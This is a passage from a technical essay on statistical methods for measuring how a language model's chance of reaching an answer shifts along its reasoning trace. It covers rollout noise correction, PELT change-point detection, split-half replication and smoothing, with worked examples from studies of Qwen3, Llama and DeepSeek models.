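The sum of squared changes has no useful lower limit for a single trace. A value that jumps from 0.50 to 1 in one step has a sum of 0.25, but one that makes the same climb in 100 equal steps has a sum of only 0.0025. A small sum therefore doesn't show that the reasoning had little effect. The sum of the absolute changes has no comparable upper limit, because it can grow indefinitely over a long series of tiny steps.

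When there are more than two possible answers, a researcher can add up the squared shifts for every answer. The limit is then the sum of p(1 − p) over all the answers, where p is each answer's starting probability. For five equally likely answers, the limit is 0.80. The noise grows by the same proportion, so the rule of thumb stays the same.

None of this applies to the confidence a model expresses in its text, which can drift predictably, whereas values from rollouts on sampled traces can't. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a separate model rate the belief expressed at the beginning and end of responses to tasks such as forecasting and reviewing papers. The change was often predictable from the starting belief, because models tended to become more confident of the view they already leaned toward.

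### Greedy paths and traces chosen for being correct

The shifts along a greedy path need not average zero, so the limit doesn't apply there.

A made-up example shows how far a greedy path can exceed the limit. Suppose the value is 0.50, and the model's next token raises it to 0.70 with probability 0.6 or lowers it to 0.20 with probability 0.4. From 0.70, the next token returns it to 0.50 with probability 0.6 or raises it to 1 with probability 0.4. The average shift is zero in both positions, as it should be. But the greedy path always takes the more likely token, so the value swings between 0.50 and 0.70 for as long as the pattern continues. Each swing adds 0.04 (the square of 0.20), so the total after 50 swings is 2.0. A sampled trace would almost certainly have left this path long before then. Augenblick and Rabin describe a similar election, in which two politicians take turns risking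 a gaffe and the odds swing back and forth until one of them makes one.

Both of Bigelow's studies use greedy base paths, so we can't use the limit to determine how much of the movement in their curves is real. The formulas for sampling noise still apply, because they depend only on how the researchers drew the rollouts.

Selecting traces that end in the correct answer also breaks the limit, since their shifts tend to be upward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly and the matter stays open until the last step. In the correct traces, the value jumps from 0.10 to 1, for a squared shift of 0.81. In the others it falls to 0, for a squared shift of 0.01. The average over all traces is

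0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09,

exactly as the equation requires. A researcher who kept only the correct traces would find nine times as much movement.

A looser limit still holds for correct traces. They make up a share v₀ of all traces and can't contribute more than v₀(1 − v₀) to the overall average, so their own average can't exceed 1 − v₀. For problems that a model solves 25% to 75% of the time, like those in *Thought Anchors*, the limit is between 0.25 and 0.75. Selecting traces in any other way that depends on how they turned out, such as leaving out very long ones, can also distort the average.

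### Removing the noise from the total

Since chance adds a known amount to each squared difference on average, a researcher can subtract it. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a general correction of this kind, along with a warning: the amount subtracted is itself an estimate from the same noisy data, so it needs correcting too, and so on. For squared differences there is a simple way out. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the correction exact on average. If neighbouring prefixes have estimated values a and b, the corrected squared shift is

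(b − a)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1) − b(1 − b)/(n − 1).

This formula for rollout curves and the error figures below are new derivations from standard results. If two estimates from 50 rollouts each are 0.50 and 0.62, their squared difference is 0.0144. Subtracting the noise terms, 0.0051 and 0.0048, gives a corrected value of 0.0045. If the estimates are 0.50 and 0.54, the corrected value is −0.0086. A true squared shift can't be negative, but researchers should keep negative results in the sum because they balance the pairs in which noise made the difference too large. Replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

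Another approach is to divide the rollouts at each prefix into two independent halves, estimate the shift from each half, and multiply the two estimates. Because their errors are unrelated, the product equals the squared shift on average, without any formula for the noise. At the real shift in the 200-step example, the two estimates might be +0.36 and +0.24, with a product of 0.086. In a flat stretch they might be +0.08 and −0.12, with a product of −0.0096.

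Averaging the product over every possible split gives exactly the subtraction formula. A single split is less precise but useful when the error of an estimate is hard to express as a formula, for example because the researcher has smoothed the counts.

Both methods give 0.09 on average for the 200-step example, but a single result can be far off. With 50 rollouts per prefix, the standard error of the corrected total is about 0.22 for subtraction and 0.31 for a single split, so we can learn almost nothing from one trace about its real movement. Averaging over 100 similar traces reduces the error for subtraction to about 0.022. With 1,000 rollouts per prefix, the error for a single trace is about 0.016, so one trace is enough.

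The corrected total is also a check on the data. For traces sampled from the model and followed through to the final answer, its average should equal v₀(1 − v₀). Augenblick and Rabin make the same comparison for more than three thousand people who forecast geopolitical events, and find that their beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Unlike people's beliefs, rollout values on sampled traces have to satisfy this equality on average, so a clear excess would point to a mistake in the procedure, such as drawing the base path and the rollouts at different temperatures.

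## Locating the steps where the outcome really shifts

A corrected total of squared shifts shows how much the true value moved along a trace, but not at which steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du and colleagues look for those steps by pooling the rollouts from whole stretches of a trace. They show that the more obvious method, comparing the rollouts at each step with those at the step before and testing every difference, works badly on long traces.

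### Why testing each step separately fails

In the 200-step example, where the true value jumps from 0.50 to 0.80 at step 121, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of getting even one. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposes the less strict goal of limiting the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

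Their correction starts from p-values, each of which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with a limit of 0.05 × i/m. The largest p-value at or below its limit passes, and so do all the smaller ones.

Benjamini and Hochberg apply their correction to a trial of heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth was for a reduction in deaths. Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so only three results pass. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's correction, the limit at rank 4 is 0.013, so the reduction in deaths passes too.

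The correction helps most when many effects are real, because each one raises the p-value limit for the next, but a reasoning trace usually has few. Suppose the counts on either side of the real shift in the 200-step example come out as expected, at 25 and 40 out of 50. The p-value is 0.0017, which would be convincing for a single planned comparison. At rank 1, however, the limit is 0.05/199 ≈ 0.00025, so the shift fails. It would pass at rank 7, but only if six other steps had smaller p-values, and this trace has no other real shifts. Over many repetitions, the real shift passes only about 30% of the time.

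### Pooling whole stretches with PELT

Du and colleagues assume that the value stays constant for a while, jumps, and then stays constant again. If so, the first 120 steps of the example provide 6,000 rollouts for estimating one value, and the last 80 provide 4,000 for estimating another. The task is to find the boundaries between these stretches, which statisticians call change points.

A formula scores how well a single probability fits all the counts in a stretch. If K of its N rollouts reach the chosen answer and p̂ = K/N, then

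cost = −[K ln p̂ + (N − K) ln(1 − p̂)].

Adding a boundary can't raise the total fitting error, so minimizing that error alone would put boundaries almost everywhere. The method therefore adds a fixed penalty for each boundary and chooses the division of the trace with the smallest sum of fitting error and penalties.

With counts at their expected values, the 200-step trace has a negative log-likelihood of 6,640.6 when treated as one stretch. A boundary between steps 120 and 121 lowers this by 480, to 6,160.5. If chance produces 35 successes out of 50 at step 57, while its neighbours have 25, a plot shows a jump of 0.20. The procedure requires stretches of at least two steps, so it would have to set steps 57 and 58 apart, which lowers the negative log-likelihood by only about 2. This takes two boundaries, and a penalty of 8 for each would add 16, so the procedure leaves the jump inside the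 flat stretch.

There are about 8 × 10^59 ways to divide 200 steps into stretches. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduced PELT (pruned exact linear time), an algorithm that finds the best division without trying them all. Moving through the trace from left to right, it considers every possible position for the most recent boundary at each step and adds the cost of the stretch since then to the best total already found for everything before it. For 200 steps, this means evaluating at most 20,100 stretches. PELT also drops any position that can no longer be the most recent boundary in a best division, which saves time without changing the result.

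A simpler method, binary segmentation, finds the best single boundary, then the best boundary within each part, and so on, but it can stop too early. Suppose the value is 0.50 throughout a 200-step trace except for steps 91 to 110, where it is 0.70. If the counts match their expected values, the best single boundary improves the fit by about 6.6, which is less than a penalty of 8, so binary segmentation finds nothing. PELT considers both boundaries together and finds them, because they improve the fit by 74, which is more than their combined penalty of 16.

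### Setting the penalty on traces where nothing happens

If each boundary counts as two extra parameters (a position and a level), the standard formulas give a penalty for 200 steps of 2 under Akaike's criterion and 5.3 under the Bayesian information criterion. Du and colleagues instead choose the penalty by simulation. For each combination of model, mode and problem set, they generate 1,000 flat series with realistic lengths, constant values between 0.02 and 0.98, and 50 simulated rollouts per step. They use the smallest penalty on a fixed list that produces no boundary in at least 98% of these series.

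Longer traces have more chances for a false boundary, so they need a larger penalty. The penalty was 5 for short answers of 11 to 15 steps, 8 for traces of about 300 steps, and 6 in most other cases.

With a penalty of 6, the procedure detected a jump of 0.10 in 54% of simulations with ten steps on each side, and in 96% with 25. The rates differ because the expected improvement in fit for a jump from 0.45 to 0.55 is about 5.0 with ten steps on each side, just below the penalty, and 12.5 with 25.

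A calibrated penalty is only valid for the cost function used to calibrate it. *Forking Fast*, by Bigelow and colleagues, reports a bug in ruptures, a widely used Python library that includes PELT. If a researcher supplies a custom cost in the wrong format, the library replaces it with a least-squares cost without warning. In the 200-step example, if the input is shares of rollouts, splitting at the real shift would then lower the cost by only 4.3, so the program would miss it with a penalty of 8. If the input is raw counts, splitting on ordinary noise would repeatedly lower the cost by more than 8, and the program would report many false boundaries. Running the program on a simulated trace with one known jump would expose either problem.

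### Checking the size and position of each jump

A boundary can mark a change in value of any size, so Du and colleagues test how large each change is. They call a step *consequential* if its advantage exceeds 0.1 in either direction. They describe the uncertainty about the value in each stretch with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability. After K successes in N rollouts, it is Beta(1 + K, 1 + N − K). They draw 100,000 pairs of values from the distributions for the stretches on either side of a boundary. They keep the boundary only if at least 95% of the pairs differ by more than 0.1 and the central 95% of the differences excludes zero.

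In the 200-step example, the estimated jump is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so it easily passes the test. Using only the 50 rollouts at steps 120 and 121 would give a standard error ten times as large.

The size test can reject a smaller jump even when the boundary passes the penalty. Suppose the share is 0.50 over ten steps and 0.62 over the next ten. Adding a boundary between them improves the fit by 7.3, more than the penalty of 6, and the jump is clearly above zero. But the probability that the jump exceeds 0.1 is only about 73%, so it fails the size test. With the same shares and 100 steps on each side, the probability would be 98%.

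The procedure must also locate the jump at a single step. Du and colleagues move the boundary along the two stretches and note every position that scores within 2 of the best one. If more than one position qualifies, they discard the boundary. In the example, with the expected counts, moving the boundary one step later worsens the score by 9.6 and moving it one step earlier worsens it by 11.2, so only one position qualifies. When the counts include noise, the procedure labels step 121 in about 94% of repetitions. By contrast, listing every jump of at least 0.20 produced about eight false entries.

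Pooling does little to locate a jump, because only the rollouts near the boundary help determine which side each step belongs to. With a jump from 0.50 to 0.60 and 50 rollouts per step, moving the boundary by one step typically raises the cost function by only 1.0, however long the stretches are. Finding the exact step would take more rollouts around the boundary. Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) similarly note in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* that tests at one precise position have almost no power to detect modest changes, and they recommend testing whether a change occurred nearby. For reasoning traces, a researcher could report a range of steps instead of discarding the boundary, unless the question requires a single sentence.

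On their real data, Du and colleagues found 17,310 boundaries for the trace's own answer. The jumps at all but one were clearly different from zero, but only 10,061 passed the size test. Of those, 7,563 also met the position requirement and counted as consequential steps, with a median jump of about 0.31.

### Power and false labels in simulated traces

Du and colleagues compared the procedure with per-step tests on simulated traces that were either flat or had one jump, with lengths and values taken from their real data. A method succeeded only if it labelled exactly the right step. To make the comparison as fair as possible, they also required the per-step test to show that the change exceeded 0.1. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of model and mode.

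| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.20 | Finds a jump of 0.30 | Flat traces with a false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled procedure | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.013–0.037% |
| Per-step test, 5% level | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| Per-step test with Benjamini–Hochberg | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% | at most 0.2% |

No threshold fixes the per-step test. When the threshold is loose enough for the test to find as many jumps as the pooled procedure, the test also marks a false jump in about half of all flat traces.

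These simulations favour the pooled procedure because the simulated value is exactly constant between jumps. The procedure also needs a check on real data because it uses the same rollouts to place a boundary and to test the size of the jump there. A search for boundaries picks the places where the data happen to differ most, so an ordinary test on the same data is not valid, as Jewell and colleagues explain. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows this with 1,000 simulated series of 2,000 numbers whose variance never changed. There were too many false positives when the same data were used to find and test a change, but not when the test used an independent part of the data.

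### The split-half test

Rollouts are easy to split this way. *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) explains that randomly dividing a set of independent yes-or-no results in two gives independent counts with the same underlying probability. Du and colleagues put the pooled procedure through the split-half test that few per-step flags had passed. They ran the procedure, with a recalibrated penalty, on 25 of the 50 rollouts at every prefix and checked the selected steps on the other 25.

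In the table, "effect kept" is the size of the change in the second half divided by its size in the first. A value of 1 would mean selection had not exaggerated the effect. "Own" means the researchers scored the answer the trace itself reached. The labelled steps column refers to the pooled procedure.

| Model | Answer scored | Steps labelled | Replicated, pooled | Replicated, per-step | Effect kept, pooled | Effect kept, per-step |
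|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | correct | 800 | 98.8% | 23.8% | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | own | 2,425 | 98.9% | 30.3% | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | correct | 1,614 | 98.7% | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | own | 2,435 | 98.4% | 28.9% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | correct | 900 | 98.3% | 19.1% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | own | 2,021 | 98.7% | 26.9% | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | correct | 304 | 96.6% | 9.9% | 0.93 | 0.15 |
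| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | own | 617 | 97.1% | 10.3% | 0.96 | 0.15 |

The replication rates are not fully comparable, because each method had to meet its own standard in the second half. With 25 rollouts per prefix, an ordinary per-step test would confirm a real jump from 0.50 to 0.80 only about 60% of the time. Effect sizes are a fairer comparison. In the thinking traces, a step that the per-step test flagged with an estimated change of 0.30 in the first half would show a change of only 0.045, on average, in the second.

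The direction of the changes gives a rough estimate of how many per-step flags were real. The change had the same direction in both halves for more than 98% of the steps that the pooled procedure selected, but for only 51% to 69% of the per-step flags. If real changes always have the same direction in both halves and noise does half the time, then between 2% and 38% of the per-step flags were real.

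The two methods mostly agree on large events. Between 86% and 93% of consequential steps have a per-step flag within one step. But per-step tests flag three to ten times as many steps, and most of these are far from a consequential one. For Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, Du and colleagues counted the flags inside stretches that PELT treats as flat and found 1.17 times as many as noise alone would produce. Noise alone would therefore produce about 85% of those flags, and slow drift could explain the rest.

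A split-half test checks only for sampling noise. If the true value rises over ten steps and the procedure wrongly assigns the whole rise to one of them, it will make the same mistake in both halves because both contain the same rise.

### How rare consequential steps are

The data come from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 30 problems from each of six mathematics collections ten times, for about 1,800 traces per model. The collections range from school word problems (GSM8K) to recent American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) exams. The models' long "thinking" mode was off for these traces, but Du and colleagues also analysed 731 thinking traces from the smallest model, on GSM8K and two AIME exams.

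When the smallest model answered without thinking, about 1.8% of its steps were consequential for its own answer on five of the collections, and 2.3% on the sixth. In its thinking traces on AIME problems, about 0.5% of steps were consequential for its own answer and about 0.2% for the correct answer.

The rate is lower partly because thinking traces are long. The difference per trace is smaller, with about 1.3 labelled steps without thinking and 0.8 with it, although the two sets of problems are not the same. The limit on real movement also keeps large shifts rare. For the correct answer, the squared shifts along a sampled trace add up to at most 0.25 on average, so traces can average fewer than three shifts of 0.30 or more, which is less than 1% of the steps in a 300-step trace. The limit is looser for the trace's own answer, because that answer depends on how the trace turned out.

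These percentages are also minimums. They leave out small changes, gradual ones and any jump that the procedure couldn't locate at a single step. Including the jumps that failed only the position requirement would raise the count by a third.

### Where the value starts and how it climbs

Du and colleagues also sorted whole traces by the shape of their curves. They call a value high if at least 32 of 50 rollouts reach the answer, so the true value is very likely above 0.5. A trace may be high throughout, never high, high at both ends with a dip between, or high at some point but not at the end. The remaining traces start low and end high. This rise counts as sudden if one step covers at least half the distance between the lowest and highest estimates, and as gradual otherwise.

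When traces were scored by the correct answer, the share that stayed high throughout rose from 24% to 61% with thinking in the smallest model. Without thinking, it rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. Nearly all of the increase came from traces that would otherwise never have been high. Du and colleagues conclude that larger models and thinking help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The data don't fully support this conclusion, because a flat curve doesn't show that the model could reach the answer without the reasoning.

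Few wrong traces were committed to their answer from the start (1% to 3% without thinking, 12.4% with it). Without thinking, the models climbed to the wrong answer suddenly in 48% to 56% of wrong traces and gradually in 39% to 46%. With thinking, the climb was sudden in 24% of wrong traces and gradual in 59%.

The distinction between sudden and gradual is less reliable than the labels for single steps because it uses raw estimates from 50 rollouts, without pooling. The 200-step example has one sudden jump of 0.30 and no other change. Noise widens the range of its estimates from 0.30 to about 0.60, so the estimated jump must be at least about 0.30 to count as sudden. By a rough calculation, the climb would be misclassified as gradual about four times in ten. Longer traces are more likely to contain extreme estimates, which makes the problem worse, so noise may explain some of the gradual climbs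 in thinking traces. Noise can't explain why more thinking traces are high throughout, since a single low estimate removes a trace from that group.

### Ramps, spikes and drift

The most serious mistakes happen when the value climbs gradually. Suppose it rises from 0.50 to 0.80 in five steps of 0.06 each. None of these steps is consequential, because none exceeds 0.1. But the long stretches before and after the climb differ by 0.30, and the procedure can attribute most of that difference to one step. In simulations, it labelled a step as consequential in 81% of traces with a five-step ramp and 67% of those with a ten-step ramp.

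Du and colleagues checked how often this might happen in real traces by halving the penalty and looking for runs of small jumps in the same direction. They found such staircases in 2% to 6% of traces when scoring the correct answer, and in 4% to 13% when scoring the trace's own answer. The highest figure was for thinking traces.

Extra rollouts can settle a doubtful case. With 200 new rollouts just before the labelled step and 200 just after it, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish a jump of 0.30 from a slope of 0.06 per step. The rollouts should be new because the old ones were used to select the step.

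The procedure also misses any change that lasts only one step, since every stretch must contain at least two. It would not label a slip that the model corrects in the next step, for example. Du and colleagues report that such one-step changes are very rare compared with consequential steps (under 0.5%). If a change lasts three to five steps, the procedure nearly always detects it and usually labels both the step where it begins and the step where it ends.

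The value can also drift slowly within a stretch. A test for a steady trend was significant in 10.6% to 15.2% of stretches, compared with 5% expected by chance. But small movements rarely lead to false labels. When every step in a simulated trace shifted the value by 0.05, 0.22% of traces received a false label.

Other methods allow for drift. In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues used a Bayesian method that let the curve slope between change points. They accepted that a trace had at least one change if the data favoured this over no change by more than nine to one. *Forking Fast* uses PELT with a cost function for several possible answers, then averages the counts within each stretch, giving nearby positions more weight. Compared with treating each stretch as flat, this weighting improved the average total variation distance by only 0.0021 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 30 rollouts per candidate token.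 The boundaries between stretches mattered much more near forking points. In one trace from a DeepSeek model, removing the boundaries raised the distance from 0.0088 to 0.2720, because the averaging blurred a sharp change.

### Searching with fewer rollouts

If the value mostly moves in one direction, a researcher can find a jump without sampling at every step. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Phi-4's developers built training data by searching for single tokens that sharply change a model's chance of success. The search compares the value at the two ends of a passage, splits the passage in half if the difference is large enough, and repeats this within each half. In the 200-step example, it would sample from about ten prefixes, so the original budget of 10,000 rollouts would allow 1,000 per prefix.

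The search can miss changes that cancel out. If the value rises from 0.50 to 0.70 at step 91 and returns to 0.50 at step 111, both ends of the trace have the same value and the search stops immediately. According to the report, the search is certain to find every token that causes such a change only if the value nearly always moves in one direction.

Other researchers keep many of the prefixes but draw very few rollouts at each. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) look for the step at which a failing trace becomes unrecoverable. They use between 4 and 16 rollouts per prefix and choose the first step from which every estimate stays at or below 0.1. This is rarely the same step as the one selected by an earlier rule, which uses the first step with the lowest estimate.

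Noise can push the lowest-estimate rule and the threshold rule in opposite directions. If the true success rate at a step is 0.20, eight rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time, so the lowest-estimate rule can choose a step where the model could still recover. If the true rate is 0.05, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed about 34% of the time. A single success raises the estimate to 0.125, which is above the threshold, and moves the chosen step later. Subhnil and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing extra rollouts at some prefixes. They find that the decisive step usually comes late in the trace, and that no single probe of the model's internal activity locates it better than a rule based only on the trace's length. Lucky successes near the end may have made some of those steps appear later than they were.

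## Checking small sets of rollouts against large ones

Pooling works only if neighbouring prefixes have similar outcome distributions. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues collected enough rollouts to examine that assumption and then relied on it to estimate curves from much smaller samples.

### The *Forking Fast* experiment

The study used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the latter of which writes longer reasoning traces. Both answered the 100 questions in tinyMMLU, a small selection from a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. The researchers drew 200 rollouts for every candidate token at each position, or 1,000 for two questions they used to develop the method. The full set contained 1.77 billion tokens.

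With this many rollouts, a researcher can estimate the curve from only 15 or 30 per candidate token and compare it with an estimate from the rest.

### What two replicates can show

In the first test, the researchers estimated the same curve from two non-overlapping sets of rollouts (replicates) and averaged the total variation distance between the two estimates over all positions. If the rollouts are independent, this distance should shrink in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of rollouts per candidate token in each set. On a log-log plot, this relationship is a straight line with a slope of −0.5.

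For the two questions with 1,000 rollouts, the slope was −0.49, so quadrupling the rollouts multiplied the distance by 0.507 instead of 0.5. The researchers also simulated independent draws by resampling the observed answers after each candidate token and applying the same token weights. The measured distance was 0.98 to 1.01 times the simulated distance.

The slopes for the 100 tinyMMLU questions were slightly shallower, at −0.48 and −0.46 for the two models. Sampling noise alone can cause this when the model is nearly certain of most answers. If an answer has a true probability of 0.01, increasing the number of rollouts from 10 to 40 lowers the average distance between replicates only from 0.018 to 0.014, because most samples of 10 don't include that answer.

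These results are good evidence that the sampling worked. If a server had returned every completion twice within a set, 200 rollouts would have been worth only 100, and the distance would have been 41% too large. Subtler kinds of dependence would show up too. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, use a standard formula for correlated samples: if every pair of rollouts has a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth

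n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Rollouts from one fixed prefix have a correlation of zero. But suppose that all the rollouts in a set also shared one randomly sampled next sentence, and that this gave them a correlation of 0.05. Then 200 rollouts would be worth 18, and no number of them could be worth more than 20. The distance between replicates would level off instead of continuing to shrink.

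However, the replicate test can't show that neighbouring prefixes are alike, because it doesn't compare them. Independent draws from one prefix follow a multinomial distribution whatever happens at the next prefix. Suppose the true value alternated between 0.30 and 0.70 at every token. Two replicates would still converge on that jagged curve with a slope of −0.5 and match the simulated noise.

### Does the jaggedness fade?

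The claim that most of the jaggedness is noise therefore rests on a different observation, that the curves become smooth between forking points as the number of rollouts grows. The strength of this evidence depends on how many rollouts there are. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between neighbouring estimates for values near 0.50, with rollouts drawn directly from each prefix.

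| Typical real shift at each step | 30 rollouts | 200 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.129 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 0.02 | 0.131 | 0.054 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.055 |

With 30 rollouts, nobody could tell the three cases apart on a plot. With 200, a real shift of 0.02 at every step would still be hard to see. It should be noticeable with 1,000, but only two questions have that many rollouts.

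The success of pooling is some further evidence that neighbouring prefixes have similar outcome distributions. If the distributions were very different, averaging their counts would make the estimates worse, but in *Forking Fast* it made them clearly better. This evidence is weak with 30 rollouts, because averaging three neighbouring estimates near 0.50 helps unless their true values typically differ by more than about 0.16.

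Du and colleagues found a 17% excess of per-step flags inside flat stretches, which gives a tighter figure. If small shifts at every step caused the whole excess, the typical shift would be about 0.027 for values near 0.50. Each of those steps is a paragraph, so the shifts at single tokens are presumably smaller.

There is good evidence that noise causes most of the jaggedness in curves with 30 rollouts. The evidence that models barely respond to ordinary tokens is much weaker, because noise could obscure many small real shifts even with 200 rollouts.

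A researcher could test this directly by averaging the noise-corrected squared shifts over all pairs of neighbouring prefixes away from the forks. An average near zero would mean that the neighbours are alike, and a clearly positive one would give the typical size of the real shifts. With 200 rollouts per prefix and 10,000 pairs, the standard error of that average is about 0.00004. A typical real shift of 0.01, whose square is 0.0001, would be just large enough to detect. As in the split-half test, the researcher should use one half of the rollouts to locate the forks and the other half to measure the shifts.

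A second public dataset, from *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), would allow a stricter version of this test. It contains 64 rollouts after each token of mathematics traces from seven models. Generating the rollouts took 4,047 GPU hours. *Cliff Tokens* sampled one trace per problem, kept it whether it was right or wrong, and used the same temperature for the traces and the rollouts. The limit on real movement therefore applies to these traces, unlike the greedy ones in *Forking Fast*.

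The hardest problems are best left out because the researchers allowed rollouts on those problems fewer tokens than the original traces. If the remaining 1,400 traces average 300 tokens, the standard error of the average corrected total is at most about 0.006, compared with a limit of up to 0.25. This is precise enough to show how much of the real movement happens at a few sharp forks and how much is spread over ordinary tokens.

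### How the smoothing works

After PELT divides the trace into stretches, *Forking Fast* smooths the counts by taking a weighted average within each stretch. The weights follow a bell curve (a Gaussian kernel) centred on the position being estimated, and the curve's width is called the bandwidth. The weighted counts then determine a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

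The 200-step example, where the true value jumps from 0.50 to 0.80 at step 121, shows why the boundaries matter. Suppose 27, 22, 29, 39 and 41 out of 50 rollouts reach the chosen answer at steps 118 to 122, respectively. The unsmoothed estimate at step 120 is 29/50 = 0.58. With a bandwidth of one step, step 120 has a weight of 1, steps 119 and 121 have 0.607, and steps 118 and 122 have 0.135. We also add one imaginary rollout for each of the two answers, which is a common Dirichlet prior.

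If the smoothing ignores the boundary, the estimate at step 120 is

(29 + 0.607 × 61 + 0.135 × 68 + 1) / (50 × 2.484 + 2) ≈ 0.60.

This is worse than no smoothing, because it includes rollouts from after the jump. If the smoothing stops at the boundary, the estimate uses only steps 118 to 120:

(29 + 0.607 × 22 + 0.135 × 27 + 1) / (50 × 1.742 + 2) ≈ 0.53.

The researchers chose the PELT penalty and the bandwidth by cross-validation. They hid part of a small sample, smoothed the rest with various settings, and kept the settings that best predicted the hidden part. This method requires no large reference set, so someone with only 30 rollouts per position can use it too.

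### How much smoothing saves

In a long flat stretch, smoothing with a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of h positions makes each estimate about as precise as one with 3.5h times as many rollouts. For a bandwidth given in tokens, this multiplier depends on the spacing between cuts, so a claim that smoothing replaces a certain number of rollouts means little unless it gives the spacing. With a bandwidth of 8 tokens and cuts at every token, 30 rollouts per position give about the same precision as 850 without smoothing. With the same bandwidth and cuts at every fourth token, the kernel covers only a quarter as many positions, and 30 rollouts give about the same precision as 210.

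For Llama, the researchers show curves reconstructed from 15 rollouts per candidate token at every fourth token. This takes 1/8 as many rollouts as 30 at every token, and about 1/53 as many as the full reference. Whether the curves are accurate enough depends on whether the question is about the flat stretches or the forks.

The researchers changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows how much each change increased the total variation distance from the reference. A larger distance means a worse estimate. Here, a fork is a place where the outcome distribution changes by at least a chosen threshold.

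| Change to the method | Effect over all positions | Effect near forks |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth across boundaries | Keeps 93–96% of the improvement | +0.0113 (Llama, threshold 0.15); +0.0091 (DeepSeek, threshold 0.10) |
| Use fixed settings instead of cross-validation | Not listed | +0.0126 (Llama, threshold 0.15) |
| Place boundaries with a least-squares cost | At most +0.0010 | +0.0003 (Llama, threshold 0.10) |

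Most positions are far from a fork, so almost any kind of smoothing gives most of the benefit when results are averaged over all positions. The boundaries and the choice of settings matter mainly near forks, which are usually what the researcher is looking for. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a method handles forks well.

### Comparing against a fair reference

To test a small sample against a large one, a researcher has to keep the two separate. If a set of n rollouts comes from a pool of N, drawn without repeats, its typical difference from the pool's estimate is

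√[p(1 − p)(1/n − 1/N)],

which is smaller than its standard error. For 32 rollouts from a pool of 64, the comparison makes the error look 29% smaller than it is. In *Forking Fast*, the researchers avoided this in their comparisons of methods by leaving the tested rollouts out of the reference.

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues found that 10 to 20 rollouts per candidate token gave nearly the same number of change points as their full 30, and suggested that they could have run the study at half the cost. But they took the smaller samples from the same 30 rollouts. An estimate from 20 of those rollouts and one from all 30 have errors with a correlation of 0.82 because they share 20 rollouts, so some of the agreement would appear even on traces where nothing changed. Similar counts also don't show that the change points were in the same places.

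*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on evaluating answers to research-level mathematics problems, similarly compares small samples with a pool of 64 rollouts. The mean error was below 0.05 with eight or more rollouts, but this result would not carry over to reasoning traces whose outcome is still open. Eight rollouts from a prefix with a value of 0.50 give an estimate that is off by about 0.14 on average. If each rollout counts as a success or a failure, the mean error could be below 0.05 only because most of the values in that study were close to 0 or 1. The overlap between the sample and the pool is a smaller problem, since it hides just 6% of the error with eight rollouts.

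Even a separate reference is noisy, which makes good and bad methods look more alike. When the true value is 0.50, an estimate from 200 rollouts has a standard error of 0.035. Suppose one method has a typical error of 0.02 and another has 0.05. Measured against this reference, their errors would appear to be about 0.041 and 0.061, so the second method's error would look 1.5 times as large as the first's instead of 2.5 times. Subtracting one method's squared error from the other's avoids this problem, because the reference noise adds the same amount to both on average.

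### More rollouts or closer spacing

For the same total number of rollouts, a researcher can draw 30 at every token or 120 at every fourth token. In a stretch where the true values barely change, both give almost the same precision after smoothing, because precision then depends on the total number of rollouts across nearby tokens.

Near a fork, the spacing matters more. The researchers filled the gaps in the unsmoothed data by drawing a straight line between measured positions. If a sharp jump of size J falls in a gap, that line is wrong by J/3 on average across the gap, however many rollouts there are at either end. For a jump of 0.30, the average error is 0.10. The error extends over 16 tokens when the cuts are 16 tokens apart, but only four when they are four apart. This helps explain why the error near forks in *Forking Fast* more than doubled when the spacing went from four tokens to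 16.

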